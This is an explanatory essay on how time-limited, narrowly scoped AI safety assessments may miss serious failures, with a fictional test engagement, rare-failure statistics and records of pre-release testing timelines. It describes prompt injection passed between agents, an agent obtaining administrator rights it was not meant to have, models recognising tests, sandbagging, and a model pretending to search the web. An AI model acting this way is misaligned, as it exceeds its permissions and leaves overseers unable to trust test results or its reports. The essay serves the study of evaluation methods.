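# Do time-limited, narrowly scoped AI assessments miss the most serious failures?

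## Bounded assessments, open campaigns and incidents

AI safety assessments test a model for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour. Developers use the results to decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards, and customers and governments use them to decide how far to trust it. Most assessments last days or weeks, look at one model, and cover a list of risks that the developer and the testers agreed beforehand. Some researchers think these limits make assessments especially likely to miss the worst failures. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), a perspective paper, warns that test scores can come to justify a release "while missing the failures that matter most in practice". One objection is that every test misses something, so a list of missed failures does not by itself show a pattern.

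### Who tests a model, and when

Testing begins inside the company developing the model. During training, the company saves versions of the model, called checkpoints, and tries them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. It also does red teaming, in which people or programs try to make the system fail and adapt as they learn how it responds. Much of this work now involves agents, which are models that act through tools, such as a command line or a browser, over many steps. To test an agent, the company builds a sandbox (a computing environment meant to isolate the model from other systems), sets a task there and records the run, which is one attempt at the task from start to finish.

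The developer then publishes a system card, a document that reports the tests and the known risks. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with two levels of safeguards, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them covers chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, hacking, misaligned behaviour and the handling of harmful requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers three tracked categories of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

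A few outside organisations also test AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a new auditing profession, lists METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular among the private evaluators. METR's tests supported Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.1 posed a low risk in automating AI research. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI), do similar work. CAISSI works through voluntary agreements and concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page from NIST, the standards agency that houses it. The White House framework of August 2026 is also voluntary but narrower, covering only hacking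 ability, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*.

All of this depends on the developer's consent. In September 2026, Anthropic reportedly left the UK institute out of pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, the first such omission, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Federation of American Scientists complains in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they choose. This overlooks tests by government institutes, though they also need the company to give them access.

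Assessment continues in a looser form after release. Developers monitor use, log incidents and pay outsiders who report vulnerabilities (bug bounties), and researchers run field tests in real workplaces. The argument for this later work is that some behaviour appears only after release. Japan AISI, another government institute, holds that an AI system's behaviour emerges from its contact with real users, data and tools. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that a released product also tends to contain several models inside a longer pipeline. A test of one model before release does not reproduce that pipeline.

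### Four limits, shown on one engagement

A bounded assessment is a test or audit with preset limits on time, target, access and the risks examined. Its scope defines what the testers may and must examine, and therefore what they leave out.

In a fictional example, a developer called Alder is about to release an office agent that reads email, keeps notes between sessions and can run code. Alder hires Tern, a firm of six testers, for ten working days. Tern gets one checkpoint, through the interface that customers will use, and a contract that names three risks: biological weapons, hacking and deception. These terms are ordinary. Brundage and colleagues report that testing rarely lasts more than a few weeks and often lasts only days, that most evaluators get the same access as the public, and that assessments with privileged access focus on biological, chemical, nuclear, cyber and deception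 risks.

The first limit Tern runs into is time. Interface faults and rate limits take up two of Tern's ten days, and the longest run in the remaining eight lasts six hours. Customers will use the agent for months, and its notes will grow. In week five at one customer, an early remark that finance approvals are a formality has become a standing rule in the notes, and the agent pays invoices without asking anyone. This is a slow-burn failure, meaning one that appears only after days, weeks or long use. More machines would not have helped much, because even if Tern ran twenty agents side by side, each run would still stop after six hours.

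The assessment targets a single checkpoint. Alder's engineers already use another version of the model, which has permission to edit live code. After release, the office agent summarises an attacker's email, and the summary carries a hidden instruction. The engineers' agent reads the summary and follows the instruction. Neither agent behaves unusually when a tester watches it alone. This is a cross-system failure, meaning one that arises between models, runs, tools or organisations rather than inside one of them. Tern's contract covers only one of the two agents.

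Tern can see only part of what happens in the runs it does perform, because it has black-box access, meaning it can send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access would add partial views such as the model's written reasoning, white-box access would add the model's weights and internal activity, and "outside-the-box" access would add the training data, logs and company documents. In one run, the agent refuses a tempting shortcut and Tern records a pass. Tern cannot read the agent's reasoning, where the agent remarks that the setup looks like a test. A model that recognizes it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, may behave differently as a result, and Tern cannot tell from outputs alone whether the agent behaves well only when it thinks it is being watched.

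The list of risks also limits what gets reported. One tester notices that the agent, stuck on a task, looks up who can reset passwords, sends that person a polite and accurate request, and so obtains administrator rights that nobody meant it to have. Each action looks harmless, but together they make a multi-step failure. The contract defines hacking as the exploitation of a software flaw, and the request contained no lie, so the episode fits none of the three headings on the list. The tester mentions it in an email, but the report leaves it out.

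Security testers would say that Tern's threat model excluded it. A threat model describes the system, its possible weak points and the situations in which they matter. It determines which tests are in scope and which results count as harm. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of testing a bank vault's security. A bank worried about burglars gives its hired intruders lockpicks and rope, while a bank worried about people who talk their way in gives them personnel files. If the vault stays shut in either test, the bank has learned only how well it resists that kind of thief.

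Tern reports no serious finding, and every sentence of its report is true.

### Three sources of evidence

Bounded assessments provide some of the evidence on whether real assessments fail as Tern's did. A test that finds a dangerous capability establishes only the minimum a model can do, because, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out, failing to find a capability does not mean it is absent. How much a clean result rules out depends on whether the testers ran too few trials (sampling error) or tested the wrong thing (coverage error), and they often cannot tell which. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as unsolved the question of whether a test has found even most of a system's vulnerabilities.

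An open-ended campaign is adversarial testing in which attackers choose their own methods and continue for as long as they keep finding failures. It can find failures that nobody had listed, and it gives a fair idea of what determined people can do. It is a poor measure of how common a failure is, because the result depends on who took part and what they knew. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, notes that a red team's make-up, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools all affect what the team finds, and that researchers doubt whether such exercises give reproducible results. Campaigns are also bounded, because someone chooses the target and decides what wins a prize.

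An incident is a harmful or unauthorised event that was not part of any test's plan, even if it began during a test. Incidents show that a failure can happen in a complete system and have consequences, which bounded assessments and open campaigns leave unsettled. They can also change a developer's judgement of risk. In the September 2026 system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty caused by recent incidents during cybersecurity tests.

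Incident records can't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many similar systems ran without trouble. They also over-represent some kinds of failure. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), whose dataset draws on court documents and regulatory filings, acknowledges that it over-represents severe cases and the financial and legal sectors, so its incident counts can't show that AI failures are mostly severe. A deeper bias affects any comparison with testing. When testers catch a flaw before release and the developer fixes it, there is usually no incident to record, so incident archives include flaws that tests missed but few that they caught. Brundage and colleagues say that the British and American institutes found safety problems that developers then fixed before launch.

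### What the claim asserts

Here, an assessment misses a failure if it gives no warning of one that the tested system already had or would foreseeably have in its intended use. If testers report a problem and executives release the model anyway, the fault is in the decision to release it, not in the assessment. Failures that the scope openly excluded are harder to classify. Tern never said that Alder's agent was safe over five weeks. If Alder's sales staff cite Tern to claim that it is, they are misreading the result. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* uses the term "evaluation deception" for treating a result that is valid in a narrow setting as evidence of broader safety. Such a case is relevant to whether bounded assessments mislead the people who rely on them, but it is little evidence of the testers' skill.

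"Systematically" means that the misses are concentrated in kinds of failure that one could name in advance, rather than scattered across all kinds by chance. The claim has two parts that are easy to confuse, and a made-up example helps to separate them. Suppose a model has 100 failures. Of these, 80 are simple ones that a single prompt or a short run can expose, and 20 are multi-step, cross-system or slow-burn. Testers find 70 per cent of the simple ones and 20 per cent of the others, so 60 in all. Suppose also that 15 of the 100 are serious.

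If seriousness is unrelated to complexity, 12 of the 15 serious failures are simple and 3 are complex. The testers then find an average of 8.4 + 0.6 = 9 of them, or 60 per cent, which is the same as their overall rate. If 10 of the 15 are complex instead, the testers find an average of 3.5 + 2 = 5.5, or 37 per cent, compared with 64 per cent of the minor failures. So the claim is true only if complex failures escape more often and serious failures are disproportionately complex. Most of the arguments for it support only the first condition.

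"Serious" also needs a measure, and the three obvious ones can rank the same failures differently. Severity is how badly a failure hurts each person or organisation it reaches. Reversibility is whether anyone can undo it. A company can withdraw a bad update within days, for example, but it cannot undo the theft of a model's weights. The third measure is the number of people affected. A chatbot that slightly worsens the judgement of a hundred million users scores low on severity and very high on the number affected, while the reverse is true of an agent that wipes one firm's records. A case can therefore support the claim on one measure but not on another.

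### Why the misses might lean one way

The best reason to expect these assessments to err in a consistent direction comes from Brundage and colleagues' account of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor assesses one part of a company's work correctly but draws a wrong conclusion about the whole. They suggest this happens because auditing what is most legible is easier than auditing what is most relevant to risk. For example, a public model with an interface and many benchmark scores is more legible than a half-documented internal tool.

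They give four forms of the error. Portfolio blindness means auditing the most visible or best-behaved system and treating a good result as a verdict on all the developer's systems. The others may include research models, previews for partners, versions for single customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Configuration drift occurs when the checkpoint stays the same but the developer adds a tool, loosens a filter or gives the model a memory, which can make an assessment's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. Even small changes matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which researchers further trained models to sound warmer. The models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points on things like conspiracy theories and medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

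Non-compositional safety, in the paper's terms, is the error of assuming that safe parts make a safe whole. A model that refuses a harmful request in one chat may still help with it when a user splits the request across several accounts. Academics demonstrated this method, and investigators later found it in real use. The last error, boundary mismatch, concerns theft. A company may guard its public interface well but its stored weights badly, and a thief who takes the weights can run the model without any of the public safeguards.

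These errors correspond closely to the three kinds of complex failure. Assessors who test one system at one point in time miss interactions between systems and problems that build up gradually. According to the paper, single-component audits mislead in "predictable ways". Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), drawing on cybersecurity, similarly argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that AI red teams look for flaws in individual models and neglect the behaviour that emerges among models, users and their surroundings. Incentives may also narrow the tests. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that developers scope their tests to confirm that a product is ready for launch rather than to find as many failures as possible.

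All of this is reasoning about how assessments could miss serious failures. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues for more and deeper audits, and some of its authors work at METR and Apollo Research, which carry out assessments. The paper checks whether its risk categories cover the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database, but not what earlier tests had missed. *The Watchtower Imperative* offers a figure that seems more direct. It reports that attackers planted malicious prompts in the AI tools of more than ninety organisations during 2025, and calls this invisible to testing before release. Such testing could not have revealed those particular attacks, but it could have covered the type of attack, since CSET describes an off-the-shelf testing tool, Garak, built around exactly that threat.

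### Why they might not

One argument for bounded testing is that a fixed test gives every model the same questions, so a developer can tell whether a new version is worse than the last, and an outsider can check the result. Testers in an open campaign may find a serious failure but be unable to tell whether a later patch fixed it. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, makes precise and repeatable measurement one of the goals of risk assessment.

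A bounded test can also be complex. The UK AI Security Institute's cyber range Zero Energy imitates a company network that went through a security review and has no deliberately planted way in, so a model must find and follow a many-step attack path by itself. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models did this. The test covered one area of risk, with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so the institute warns that the results do not describe the public product. The test still exposed a dangerous ability to chain many attack steps together. Similar ingenuity may also expose failures that develop slowly. Tern, for example, could have loaded the office agent's notes with a month of synthetic history and started the run in week five. But it would first have had to suspect the notes, so the main question may be whether testers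 lack time or don't know what to look for.

Abstraction errors can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that strong controls may keep the risk low even when a model has worrying tendencies. A test of the model alone leaves out those controls. If narrow tests are as likely to overstate danger as to understate it, they have no consistent bias toward missing serious failures.

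The remaining objection is hindsight, which applies most strongly to incidents. No test of finite length can explore every path an agent might take, and whichever unexplored path leads to disaster will look like an obvious omission afterwards. When investigators trace harm back through six steps, for example, those steps were one path among thousands before the event.

### Findings that would count for each side

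The most useful cases are those in which a bounded assessment and a wider investigation covered the same system at about the same time. They support the claim only if the wider investigation found serious failures that the assessment missed, and if those failures mostly involved several steps, spanned several systems or developed slowly. Relaxing the relevant limit, by allowing more days, more systems, deeper access or a longer list of things to test, should then reveal them. A flaw planted by researchers provides the cleanest test, because they know the answer beforehand and hindsight can't bias the result.

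The claim that bounded assessments miss the most serious failures is weaker if these assessments catch serious failures about as often as trivial ones, or if a few hundred more trials of the same kind would have caught what they missed. It is also weaker if attackers with unlimited time mostly find more examples of what the short test had already found. An incident with no earlier assessment for comparison supports neither side, however bad it was, unless someone can show what an ordinary two-week test of that system would have reported.

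## How much a clean test result can rule out

Suppose Tern runs Alder's office agent 1,000 times and sees no failure. The failure rate could still be above zero, but a short calculation gives an upper limit on it, at least for the conditions Tern tested.

### The rule of three

If each trial independently has a chance p of failing, the chance that all n trials pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which all n trials would pass only 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this formula for n above 30 and urges surgeons to remember it when colleagues report operations without complications.

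After 1,000 clean trials the bound is 0.3 per cent. If customers use the agent ten million times a day, that bound allows up to 30,000 failures a day. The test result is also compatible with far fewer failures, or none.

The same formula gives the chance that a flawed model passes. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates this chance for several test sizes. In the table, 520 is the number of prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and 2,100 is the size of the largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed.

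| True failure rate | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

*Chance that a test finds no failures at all*

Small tests are good at detecting common failures. If a model fails on one in 100 prompts, a test of 299 prompts has a less than 5 per cent chance of missing the failure. If it fails on one in 10,000, the test needs about 30,000 prompts to achieve the same.

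These figures assume that trials are independent, which is rarely true. Test writers often produce families of prompts from one template, and a model tends to pass or fail a whole family. With ten prompts to a family and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their results, 1,000 prompts carry roughly as much information as 526 independent ones, so the bound nearly doubles, to 0.57 per cent. Kaur also points out that an expert who tries a hundred attacks, each building on the last, has run only one trial. Some published results don't even give the number of trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that a reported 0 per cent, with no number of trials and no rounding rule, does not establish that there were zero failures.

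### Sampling error and coverage error

More trials lower the 0.3 per cent bound, but only for the kinds of use that the trials represent. If 5 per cent of real use is unlike anything in Tern's test, Tern knows nothing about the failure rate there, and it could be as high as 100 per cent. The bound on the overall rate then becomes 0.95 × 0.3 + 5, or about 5.3 per cent. A million clean trials of the same kind would lower this only to about 5.0 per cent, because they reduce the allowance for sampling error but not the 5 points allowed for coverage error.

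Kaur goes further, arguing that without some assumption linking test inputs to real ones, a clean test places no upper limit on failures in use. Test inputs can differ widely from real ones. On one measure of text similarity, prompts in the standard attack benchmarks score about 0.18 against each other and 0.06 against real user queries. However, Kaur compared the benchmarks with ordinary traffic, so they may still resemble what attackers send.

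OpenAI has published a case in which a test score stayed at zero while the rate of unsafe replies in real use rose. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared models' results on the company's standard test prompts with their behaviour in ChatGPT. On extremist content, both GPT-5 and its successor GPT-5.1 scored 0 per cent unsafe on the test. In ChatGPT, the rate rose about eighteenfold between the two models, from 0.1 to 2 per 100,000 replies. The test set may have been too small to catch anything so rare, or it may have lacked the kinds of request that GPT-5.1 had begun to get wrong, and either would produce a score of zero.

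### Failures that take longer than the test

A failure that cannot appear before day 60, perhaps because the agent's notes take that long to fill up with bad rules, has zero chance of appearing in a 15-day test. The chance that at least one of N copies shows it is 1 − (1 − 0)ᴺ, which is also zero. Running a thousand copies would give Tern 15,000 days of operation, or 41 years, but would not show how the agent behaves after day 15.

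If the failure did not depend on elapsed time and instead had a one in 1,000 chance of occurring on any day, the same thousand copies would produce about fifteen failures, and running many copies would be a good substitute for waiting. Parallel testing can therefore catch failures that are merely rare, but not those that need something to accumulate. Starting a copy with artificial history, as Tern could have done, helps only if that history resembles what real use would have produced.

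### Failures that take several steps

Suppose a failure requires four steps, and an agent manages each one time in ten. A run that starts from scratch has a 0.1⁴, or 0.01 per cent, chance of completing all four. The chance of the failure occurring at least once in 1,000 isolated runs is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10 per cent, so Tern would miss it about nine times out of ten.

Runs are much more likely to complete the chain if they can pass their progress to later runs, as OpenAI's agents did in the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The first run to find a password saves it, and later runs start at step two. Even if no run attempts more than one step, each step then takes ten runs on average and the whole chain takes about forty. A hundred runs have a 99 per cent chance of completing the chain this way, compared with 1 per cent if they are isolated. With 1,000 runs,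 there are 250 for each step, and the chance that all 250 fail at a given step is about four in a trillion.

This arithmetic assumes that the steps come in a fixed order, that every attempt has the same independent 10 per cent chance of success, and that whatever a run gains stays usable, so nobody changes the password. Independence is the weakest of these assumptions. If a step fails because the software has no flaw to exploit, it will fail on every run, and sharing progress won't help. Conversely, one hidden weakness might make all four steps easy, and then even isolated runs would succeed far more often than 0.01 per cent of the time.

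In a published evaluation, two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models attempted a four-step task, with ten tries from a prepared starting point at each step, and failed all forty. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculated how many attempts an agent could make in use before that record no longer supports a claim, at 97.5 per cent confidence, that its chance of finishing is at most 1 per cent. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, a standard bound allows 169 attempts and a computer-assisted proof allows 185. If the agent keeps its progress, the limit is 10. These figures assume that an agent in real use has no better chance at any step than it had from the prepared start, which the test did not check.

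So even 1,000 isolated runs can leave a coverage error, because none of them tests what happens when runs share progress. The time limit is only partly responsible, because scoring also matters. About 100 of those runs would have passed the first step and ten the second. A tester who recorded partial progress would have had a clear warning, while one who scored only completed attacks would most likely have reported no successes.

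### Forecasting from near misses

The rule of three uses only the count of failures, so testers who also measure how close a model came to failing can do better, at least for single replies. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same request may get many refusals and then one harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When they took only the model's most likely answer to each request, 1.6 per cent of the requests produced something harmful. After 10,000 answers to each request, 74 per cent had done so at least once.

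In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this hidden variation to forecast rare failures. For each test query, they estimate p, the probability that it produces the bad behaviour, which can be informative even when no failure has been observed. They convert p into a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values. They then plot each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for many distributions these points fall close to a straight line. Extending the line to a share of one in 100,000 gives a forecast for the worst query among 100,000.

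The forecasts were fairly good. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the worst among 90,000, for requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes and models they tried, 72 per cent were that close. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Most of these tests tracked the probability of one specific harmful sentence, and none covered more than a thousandfold increase in scale, whereas a popular model answers billions of queries.

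The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried it on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring risk as the probability that a reply opens with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They attribute this to inputs that are common enough to appear in deployment but too rare to appear in the test. In one constructed example, a special attack makes up 0.32 per cent of prompts. A test of 44 prompts usually contains none, and a deployment of 891 almost always contains at least one. When the test contains none, the line describes only ordinary prompts. No method of extrapolation will fix this if scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones.

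Newer methods can estimate rare failure rates with far fewer samples. Angell and colleagues push a copy of the model towards unsafe answers, count the failures, and correct for the push, which takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) amplifies failures by using the change that safety training made to a model. Of its 41 estimates, 37 fell within a factor of three of the measured rate, and the method estimated rates of about one in 100,000 from some 1,000 labelled runs. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) needs no second model and concentrates its samples on half-finished replies that seem to be heading for failure. An outside firm with Tern's access could not use any of these methods, because they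 need the model's weights, internal activity or word probabilities. They also start from a known type of failure. Wording alone can greatly change the failure rate. Angell and colleagues found that one of 25 polite rephrasings of a request raised the chance that Phi-4, another small model, would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19 per cent.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI addressed coverage directly by taking real conversations with an earlier model, having the new model write the next reply, and counting the misbehaviour. For behaviours whose real rate later changed by at least half, this method correctly predicted the direction of change in 92 per cent of cases where a comparison was possible, against 54 per cent for the company's standard test prompts. On GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. The worst forecast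 underestimated by a factor of 21 how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The team traced most of that error to differences between the simulation and the live product.

Even a very large simulation cannot rule out the rarest failures. With about 700,000 real conversations to check after release, the team could rule out new kinds of misbehaviour only if they occurred more often than roughly 3 in 100,000. The rule of three would lower that threshold to 0.4 in 100,000, but it holds only if testers recognise a failure the first time they see one, and the team assumed that its automated audit might need ten examples. A catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Because the method replays one reply at a time, it is also a poor guide to what a model would do over the following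 weeks.

### A comparison with new drugs

Researchers have measured how often serious problems surface after a drug passes a bounded test. Downing and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median of 11.7 years, 32 per cent had a later safety event (Brennan, 2017, *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*). There were 123 events: 61 boxed warnings, which are the most prominent kind on a drug's label, 59 safety communications and three withdrawals. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a later study of 52 cancer drugs, found safety actions for 69 per cent, but it also counted ordinary new warnings, so the two percentages aren't comparable.

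Most of the trials behind a drug approval enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, The Hospitalist reported. By the rule of three, a trial of 1,000 patients that finds no cases of a side effect still cannot rule out that it affects three in every 1,000, and a six-month trial cannot detect harm that takes a year to appear. In an interview quoted in Pharmacy Times' *Drug Safety Concerns Often Noted After Receiving FDA Approval*, Downing said the risks emerged on average four years after approval.

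AI testing has both advantages and disadvantages compared with drug trials. Testers can run thousands of copies of a model, restore an earlier state and try again, which no drug trial can do. But developers keep changing a model's tools and instructions, while a drug stays the same after approval. Some people also search for ways to make a model fail and share their progress, which patients don't do with drugs. The one-third figure is therefore not an estimate of how many AI models have serious undiscovered flaws. It also doesn't show that trials miss the worst problems in particular, because the study did not count the problems that trials had caught, and only three of the 222 drugs had to be withdrawn from the market.

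## Outside testing in the days before a model's release

Outside testers have usually had between three days and three weeks to test a new AI model, which is brief compared with drug trials. The blogger miclchen gathered the published figures in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, with help from Claude Opus 4.6, quoting system cards and testers' own reports. The last column below gives each period in weekdays.

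| Model and release date | Tester | Reported time | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 5 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | three weeks | about 15 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | two weeks | about 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 3 |
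| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 |

*Time that outside testers had with a model before its release*

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Every period in the table is shorter, including the UK institute's three days with Opus 4.6, though the first two models in the table came out before the code. AEF-1, a separate standard for outside evaluations, gives the same figure for "substantially novel systems", which may not include Opus 4.6 because it was an update to a model the institute had tested in November.

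The list leaves out models with no published dates, so it may not be typical. It also understates how long some outsiders had worked with a model. Red-teamers had access to versions of GPT-4o starting in early March 2024, about ten weeks before its launch. Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

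In July 2026, some testers complained that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks, as Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. The published figures only partly support this. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from six days to three weeks in under a year, then fell to two weeks. The UK institute's time with Anthropic's models fell from eight days to three working days, and it had none with Mythos 5.1 before that model's release in September 2026. The British government said the institute was still working closely with Anthropic. The system card for Mythos 5.2, which came out on 9 November, again has a section on the institute's testing, as Mowshowitz (2026) shows in his review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September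 2026, done in partnership with Anthropic and without payment.

### Three days with Claude Opus 4.6

The UK institute already had a method for testing whether a model would sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated scenarios in which a model works as a research assistant inside an AI company and has chances to do so. According to Anthropic's system card, the institute tested an early version of Opus 4.6 for three working days, found no sabotage, and compared the model with two predecessors. It later confirmed that its findings seemed to hold for the final model.

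The institute also explained how the result could mislead. The model might sabotage research so rarely that the tests missed it, which would be a sampling error. It might also wait until it was confident it would not be caught, or behave well because it recognised the test. The institute had tried only a limited number of scenarios and had tested no other route to harm, so any failures outside those scenarios would be missed through coverage errors.

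Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received one version of the model on 24 January and another on 26 January, before the launch on 5 February. Apollo found no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model often remarked that it seemed to be under evaluation. Apollo concluded that learning much more would require substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. It agreed with Anthropic that its work should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment. The arrangement failed because Anthropic released the model without the opinion it had sought, but this was not a case of a missed flaw, since Apollo never gave the model a clean result.

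Later evidence suggests that the pre-release assessments missed some problems, though no serious ones have come to light. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR noted some misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had not caught, all of low severity, and suspected that more remained undetected. It still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks with no major incident.

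In Anthropic's internal tests of the same model, a small pilot exposed a serious gap by changing the setting, while open-ended audits mostly added detail to what the fixed tests had found. The standard behavioural audit used text. In the pilot, the auditing program could also give the model a simulated desktop with a spreadsheet application, and it got the model to write, in a spreadsheet, detailed instructions for making mustard gas. Opus 4.5 did similarly badly in the pilot, so this weakness had probably been present when Anthropic released that model. In the open-ended audits, twenty agents investigated in parallel, a model read their findings and proposed twenty new directions, and the cycle repeated about fifty times. These audits found nothing broadly inconsistent with the fixed tests, but they did show, for example, that the model occasionally helped to make controlled drugs when a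 request used molecular formulas.

### Whether the model recognises the test

Counting how often a model mentions being tested is a poor way to measure the difficulty Apollo had with Opus 4.6. In the UK institute's tests, Opus 4.6 brought up the subject in 2.3 per cent of interactions, compared with about 11 per cent for both Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, yet it was the best of the three at recognising a test. When the institute showed it two conversations and asked which was the evaluation, it chose correctly 80 per cent of the time, against 72 per cent for Opus 4.5 and 62 per cent for Sonnet 4.5. Guessing would score 50 per cent. When shown a single test conversation, Opus 4.6 identified it as a test 45.5 per cent of the time, about three times as often as either predecessor.

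A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently in it. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a test in which the model had reason to believe that high scores might lead the developer to remove its abilities or block its release. A model that wanted to avoid this could deliberately do badly, which is known as sandbagging. GPT-5.5 answered almost everything correctly, but it often seemed to know what the testers were looking for. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that 52 per cent of the model's reasoning records showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control versions.

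In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, tested the effect on behaviour more directly by giving models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the differences were small on average, but that models reasoned longer and more critically, and answered more cautiously, when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the lab, said that in newer ones "that's actually no longer visible".

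There is good evidence that models can recognise tests, but much less that they hide serious misbehaviour during them. A small average effect is only partly reassuring, because a model that behaved differently in one case out of a thousand would barely change the average. One promising response is to use inputs that don't look like tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) measures how often a model reasons about the way it is being tested or graded. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, did this more than GPT-5.5 on a set of alignment tests, especially when it faced impossible coding tasks, but it hardly ever did so on replayed conversations with real users.

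### What a short window removes

When time is short, testers first give up designing new tests. With one to three weeks, they can use basic prompting, public benchmarks and attacks they already know, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). They usually cannot invent methods, adapt old ones, build software suited to the model or rerun a test that broke. They are left with tests written for earlier models, which cover the failures that people already expected.

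Money can limit testing as much as time can. EquiStamp, a testing company, received a request for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark that would use unpublished software flaws. Its head, Chris Canal, told Axios that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and that his firm would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

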